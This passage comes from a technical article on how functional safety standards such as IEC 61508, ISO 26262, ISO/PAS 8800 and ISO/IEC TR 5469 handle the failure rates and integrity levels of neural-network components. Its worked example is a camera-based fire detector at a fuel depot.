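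| Few enough hardware breakdowns | Nothing |
| Enough spare hardware to survive a fault | Nothing |
| A complete specification of the fires to detect | Nothing, because the test fires come from the same specification |
| Sound software around the network | Only that no fault appeared during the test |
| Control of later changes | Nothing |

An omission in the specification can affect both the training data and the test data. Methanol, for example, burns with a flame that is almost invisible in daylight. If the depot stores methanol and the specification doesn't mention it, neither set of recordings will include a methanol fire, and the network will pass its test. A review of the stored substances would find the omission before anyone collected recordings.

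The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 lets a developer infer the numerical target from the other requirements, but not the reverse. A claim based on a long operating history comes closest to an exception, but Braband and Schäbe found such histories hard to accumulate.

The standard has a separate scale, *systematic capability*, for how well a component meets the requirements against systematic faults. It runs from SC 1 to SC 4, matching the four SILs. An accurate data sheet for the fire detector would therefore need two entries: "misses fewer than 1 in 200 fires of the listed kinds, at 95% confidence" and "systematic capability: not assessed".

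### Charging the model's errors to the random-failure budget

Braband and Schäbe set the SIL by the consequences of a failure, whatever technology the system uses. On this basis, a nursing robot that carries patients or gives them medicine would surely need a SIL, while speech recognition might need one, depending on what the machine does with the words. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, the required level of safety also does not depend on whether a system uses AI.

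The assessor then analyses the model and counts its errors towards the limit on random failures, so at the depot they would add the 0.005 to the failure probabilities of the camera and the contactors.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects this use of random failures. Software failures are systematic, and Khlaaf argues that measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and does not help find the design faults behind them. In one of Khlaaf's examples, two processes in a program access the same variable at the wrong moment. Knowing that this happens once in 10,000 runs would not lead an engineer to the cause.

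"Infeasible" is too strong a word for demonstrating a limit such as 0.005, because testers demonstrated a stricter one for the software at Sizewell B, and the calculation only requires the inputs to vary randomly. Khlaaf does not object to probabilities in general, since one of the paper's risk tables rates a hazard as "occasional" if its probability is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. But the objection about causes is correct, because a rate of 1 in 200 could mean that the misses are scattered or that they are all methanol fires, and only an investigation of the causes would distinguish the two.

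Braband and Schäbe intend their analysis of the model to provide that investigation, but it is the weakest part of their proposal. The developer must disclose the model, and the assessor checks it against established scientific theory or an equivalent model. This works for a train's braking curve, which follows from physics, but no comparable theory describes what a fire looks like in pixels.

They offer the *universal approximation theorem* as a partial substitute. Under this theorem, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it has enough nodes. They therefore suggest using such a network and justifying its size. But the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist. Training on a limited set of fires may not find them, and the theorem can't be used to check whether it has.

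Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that the problem is open and reduce it to a small challenge. Someone receives a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes, and has to build a classifier for a safety-related decision with a given SIL. Braband and Schäbe ask under what assumptions that person could write a safety argument that satisfies IEC 61508, and how they could check those assumptions in practice. They conclude that if nobody can do this for points on a plane, at least some kinds of AI are unusable for safety-related functions.

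### What IEC 61508 means by "not recommended"

A table of design techniques in IEC 61508-3:2010, the software part of the current standard, lists "artificial intelligence / fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. This entry seems to rule out the fire detector, and readers often take it as a ban on AI, but it is narrower than that in two ways.

A developer may still use a "not recommended" technique after explaining the reasons during safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor.

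The entry is also limited by subject. Braband and Schäbe quote the standard's explanation, which concerns AI that forecasts faults, corrects them, or supports maintenance and supervision. An example would be a program that detects a failing sensor in a control system and rewrites the control logic to work without it. The next entry in the table, also not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4, is dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. Both techniques could leave a control system in an untested state. The entry on AI does not apply to the fire detector, because the detector does not repair anything and carries out the safety function itself, with parameters that stay fixed after training.

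This removes one obstacle, but the rest of IEC 61508-3 still applies. Its methods assume that engineers can trace each piece of software back to a specification and analyse how it works. Even though the entry is about fault correction, a developer still has no systematic capability to state on the data sheet.

### Adding a duty to reduce the risk further

Kläs and colleagues avoid the conversion problem by pairing the numerical target with a separate claim that the remaining risk is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). To support that claim, the developer must keep making improvements until the next one would cost too much for the safety it adds.

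Each claim makes up for a weakness in the other. A network that misses one stop sign in 200 may be the best that current technology can produce and still be far too dangerous for a car. The fire detector might meet its target even though its developer could easily improve it. Suppose its true miss rate is 0.0045, and that doubling the number of training recordings would cut this to 0.003 for €50,000. Doubling them again would cost €100,000 and reduce the miss rate only to 0.0029. The developer should probably pay for the first doubling, although the target does not require it, but could justify stopping before the second.

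Nobody knows well enough which measures work. For conventional software, a developer can follow the list of techniques for the required SIL. No such list for networks has comparable experience behind it, and there is no evidence for choosing a pass mark for most of the quality measures that researchers have proposed. Kläs and colleagues propose that developers track the gain from each measure and stop when it levels off, then use data from operation to learn which measures were effective.

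This is a workable rule for training, but a levelling curve shows only that one approach has stopped bringing improvement. At the depot, more recordings may no longer help, but a heat-sensitive camera might still halve the misses. The ALARP claim therefore needs a comparison with other designs as well as a record of diminishing returns. An assessor who accepts both claims has accepted a safety argument, but this doesn't establish a SIL, so a customer who needs the label "SIL 2" still doesn't have it.

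### Two separate assignments in aviation

Civil aviation never combined the failure probability objective and the development assurance level in one label. The airport sign alert has an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, and it would normally also need development assurance level D, the lowest level with any requirements, because its failure is minor.

Pai fits the network into this scheme with a fault tree that has one entry for random hardware failures and another for a malfunction of the learned component, which Pai defines as insufficient performance. Like Braband and Schäbe, Pai adds the network's failure probability to that of the hardware. But listing the network's failures separately is better, because the usual remedies for hardware failures do not work on the network's errors.

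The scheme works least well for the most critical functions. Testers can demonstrate the limit for the sign alert, but a network whose failure would be catastrophic would need a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which no practical test can demonstrate. It would also need level A, and methods such as tracing every line of code to a requirement reveal little about a network's parameters. Neither the testing nor the development methods could then make up for the other's limits. The practical solution is to design the aircraft so that no network has such a role on its own, as Pai's example does by relying on the pilot.

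### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 sorts each use of AI by technology class (I to III) and by *usage level*, which describes the part the AI plays in the safety function. It does not assign SILs to AI. Here are the six usage levels, with examples from the depot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, which can act automatically on its decisions | The network shuts off the pumps |
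| A2 | Part of the system, but makes no automatic decisions for it | A network reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps write the shut-off program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool helps write a status display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network spots leaks early, so fires are rarer |
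| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network on a separate computer counts lorries |

At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class, and the AI may continue learning in service. At all other levels, the AI must stop learning before use. Class I technology can follow existing standards at these levels, while Class II needs additional requirements chosen for the application. According to the report, no sufficient set of requirements is known for Class III.

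Read literally, the table offers no acceptable way to use Class III AI at level C, even though level C includes AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure is not critical. On that reading, the depot could not add a Class III leak detector, although it would be allowed to operate without one. The classification is only an example in an informative document, so it does not prohibit anything, but an assessor who applied it mechanically could make a plant less safe.

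The report lists statistical evaluation among the evidence to consider when justifying both Class II and Class III technology, but its table has no sufficient methods for Class III. These are compatible if a measured failure rate is admissible evidence for Class III but not enough by itself. The fire detector's 598 recordings would then support the argument without completing it. A neural network's class can vary between applications, because it depends on whether the developer can identify suitable methods for the application. A developer with a narrow operating domain and good test data has a better case for Class II than one whose camera must work anywhere.

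Ladkin's first objection is that the report is purely informative and so contains no requirement that anyone could claim to meet, yet courts may treat it as a guide to the state of the profession. The second is that the report describes an AI system as a conventional algorithm querying a model that stores knowledge, which does not fit an adaptive controller. For example, NASA landed an MD-11 airliner using engine thrust alone, with a network that converted the pilot's ordinary control inputs into thrust commands. The network was itself the controller, so the description of a harmless algorithm querying it does not apply.

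The second objection is now somewhat weaker. The passage Ladkin quotes differs from the one in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, which describes a model combined with its parameters. The part that existing standards can handle is now the model without its parameters, meaning the code that runs the network. A controller with fixed parameters fits that description. The MD-11's network also adapted during flight, and the report does not allow learning in service for anything above level D.

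### Why hourly hardware targets do not cover model errors in cars

The hourly limits in ISO 26262, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D, apply only to random hardware failures. If a neural network misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the hardware calculation does not change, and a car with sufficiently reliable chips would still meet the limit.

The gap comes from how ISO 26262 defines a malfunction. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard assumes the specification is safe and deals with departures from it. The standard also expects developers to correct every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system.

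ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken. For cars that drive without constant supervision, it suggests breaking down the vehicle's acceptable risk into performance figures for its components. Werling and colleagues criticise it for being vague about how to do this.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the two earlier standards to machine learning. It has a section on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, but according to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that somebody has already derived the error rates for the AI component. They add that it does not vary its methods by integrity level, so the same list of methods applies to a network for an ASIL B function and one for an ASIL D function.

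The three documents can apply to different parts of one product. For a system that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves any conventional program that prepares the model's input under ISO 26262.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) derives requirements for a camera that detects stop signs. The analysis starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and converts it to a probability of missing any one sign, using the number of signs a car is likely to pass. It then accounts for how many images the car needs to confirm a sign and how far away it must start braking. The resulting requirement is that the network must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it. A second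 requirement appears to allow false detections in up to 1% of images without a sign.

The order of the steps is right, but the derivation contains no figure for the permitted misses, so nobody can check whether 95% follows from it. A network could also meet the 95% by missing one sign in twenty in every image, the same weakness as in the airport example. At ten images a second, false detections in 1% of images would mean six a minute, so the car needs a later stage to filter them out.

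### A failure probability does not convert to an ASIL

Werling and colleagues describe the framework that BMW used for its first car that lets the driver look away, which it does in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. One of their examples, with illustrative numbers, is a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. A car encounters one every 50 hours, and if it fails to react, it crashes and kills someone with probability 0.1. They allow 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from this cause, so the permitted probability of failing to react is

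10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

At one encounter every 50 hours, this is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, at the strict end of the SIL 3 range. ISO 26262 does not use that figure, and its own ratings give ASIL B, the second-lowest level, for this example. The ASIL alone does not show how small the permitted probability is, and a developer who worked only from the probability might apply much stricter development methods than the standard requires.

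BMW's framework applies the development methods for the assigned ASIL to faults in hardware and software, and uses statistics for the errors that remain in perception. Werling and colleagues justify keeping the development methods by saying that there is still no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically.

Another mismatch is that redundancy can reduce the failure probability without relaxing the development requirements. In the example, a camera, a radar and a lidar each have their own channel, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. This reduces the failure probability to the extent that the channels fail independently. However, ISO 26262 allows a lower ASIL for a channel only if each channel could meet the original safety requirement by itself. None of them can, since each sometimes misses an obstacle, so all three must keep ASIL B.

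A failure probability and an integrity level are easier to separate when a driver is watching the road. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping assistant that could steer so sharply that no driver could correct it. A simple limiter on the steering force, developed to ASIL D and containing no learned parts, prevents this without any perception. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, so these need no ASIL. A rate such as one failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable for them, and a field test of about 3,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence. The assistant's neural network would then have a demonstrated failure rate but no integrity level.

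### The standards in December 2026

How the fire detector can achieve a SIL depends on two documents still in preparation: the next edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027, and ISO/IEC TS 22440, its companion specification for Class II software.

That specification has three parts. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body, states that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use together with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. The Serbian standards institute records that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft needs a further vote before publication. The scopes of Parts 1 and 2 cover properties,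 risk factors, methods and architectures, but mention no failure rates. Numerical targets would therefore continue to come from standards such as IEC 61508.

A depot that needs a SIL 2 function can more simply use conventional heat detectors to meet the SIL. The camera can then shut off the pumps earlier as an extra measure, provided that its failure cannot disable the heat detectors. The camera's failure probability of 0.005 is still useful to the operator, but the SIL claim does not depend on it.

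The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write technical standards for aircraft, has been preparing ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning. The standard was still a draft in 2025. The committee had split over whether a model has a failure rate, so a developer should check which view the standard supports before relying on it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted such rates in an earlier draft. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

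| Document | Latest step | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | In force | A target for each safety function, normally compared only with random hardware failures |
| IEC 61508, next edition | Vote on first part closed in November 2026 | The draft keeps the targets but holds that systematic failures cannot in general be quantified |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | None of its own; accepts statistical bounds on a model's errors as evidence |
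| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Comments on Part 3 closed in April 2026 | None in the scopes of Parts 1 and 2 |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition | Hourly limits for random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition | An acceptable risk for the vehicle, from which developers derive component figures |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Error rates for the AI component, derived beforehand from the vehicle's requirements |
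| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft in 2025 | Disputed within the committee in 2023 |
| EASA rules on machine learning | Moving to requirements for each area in September 2026 | An earlier draft accepted failure rates for models |
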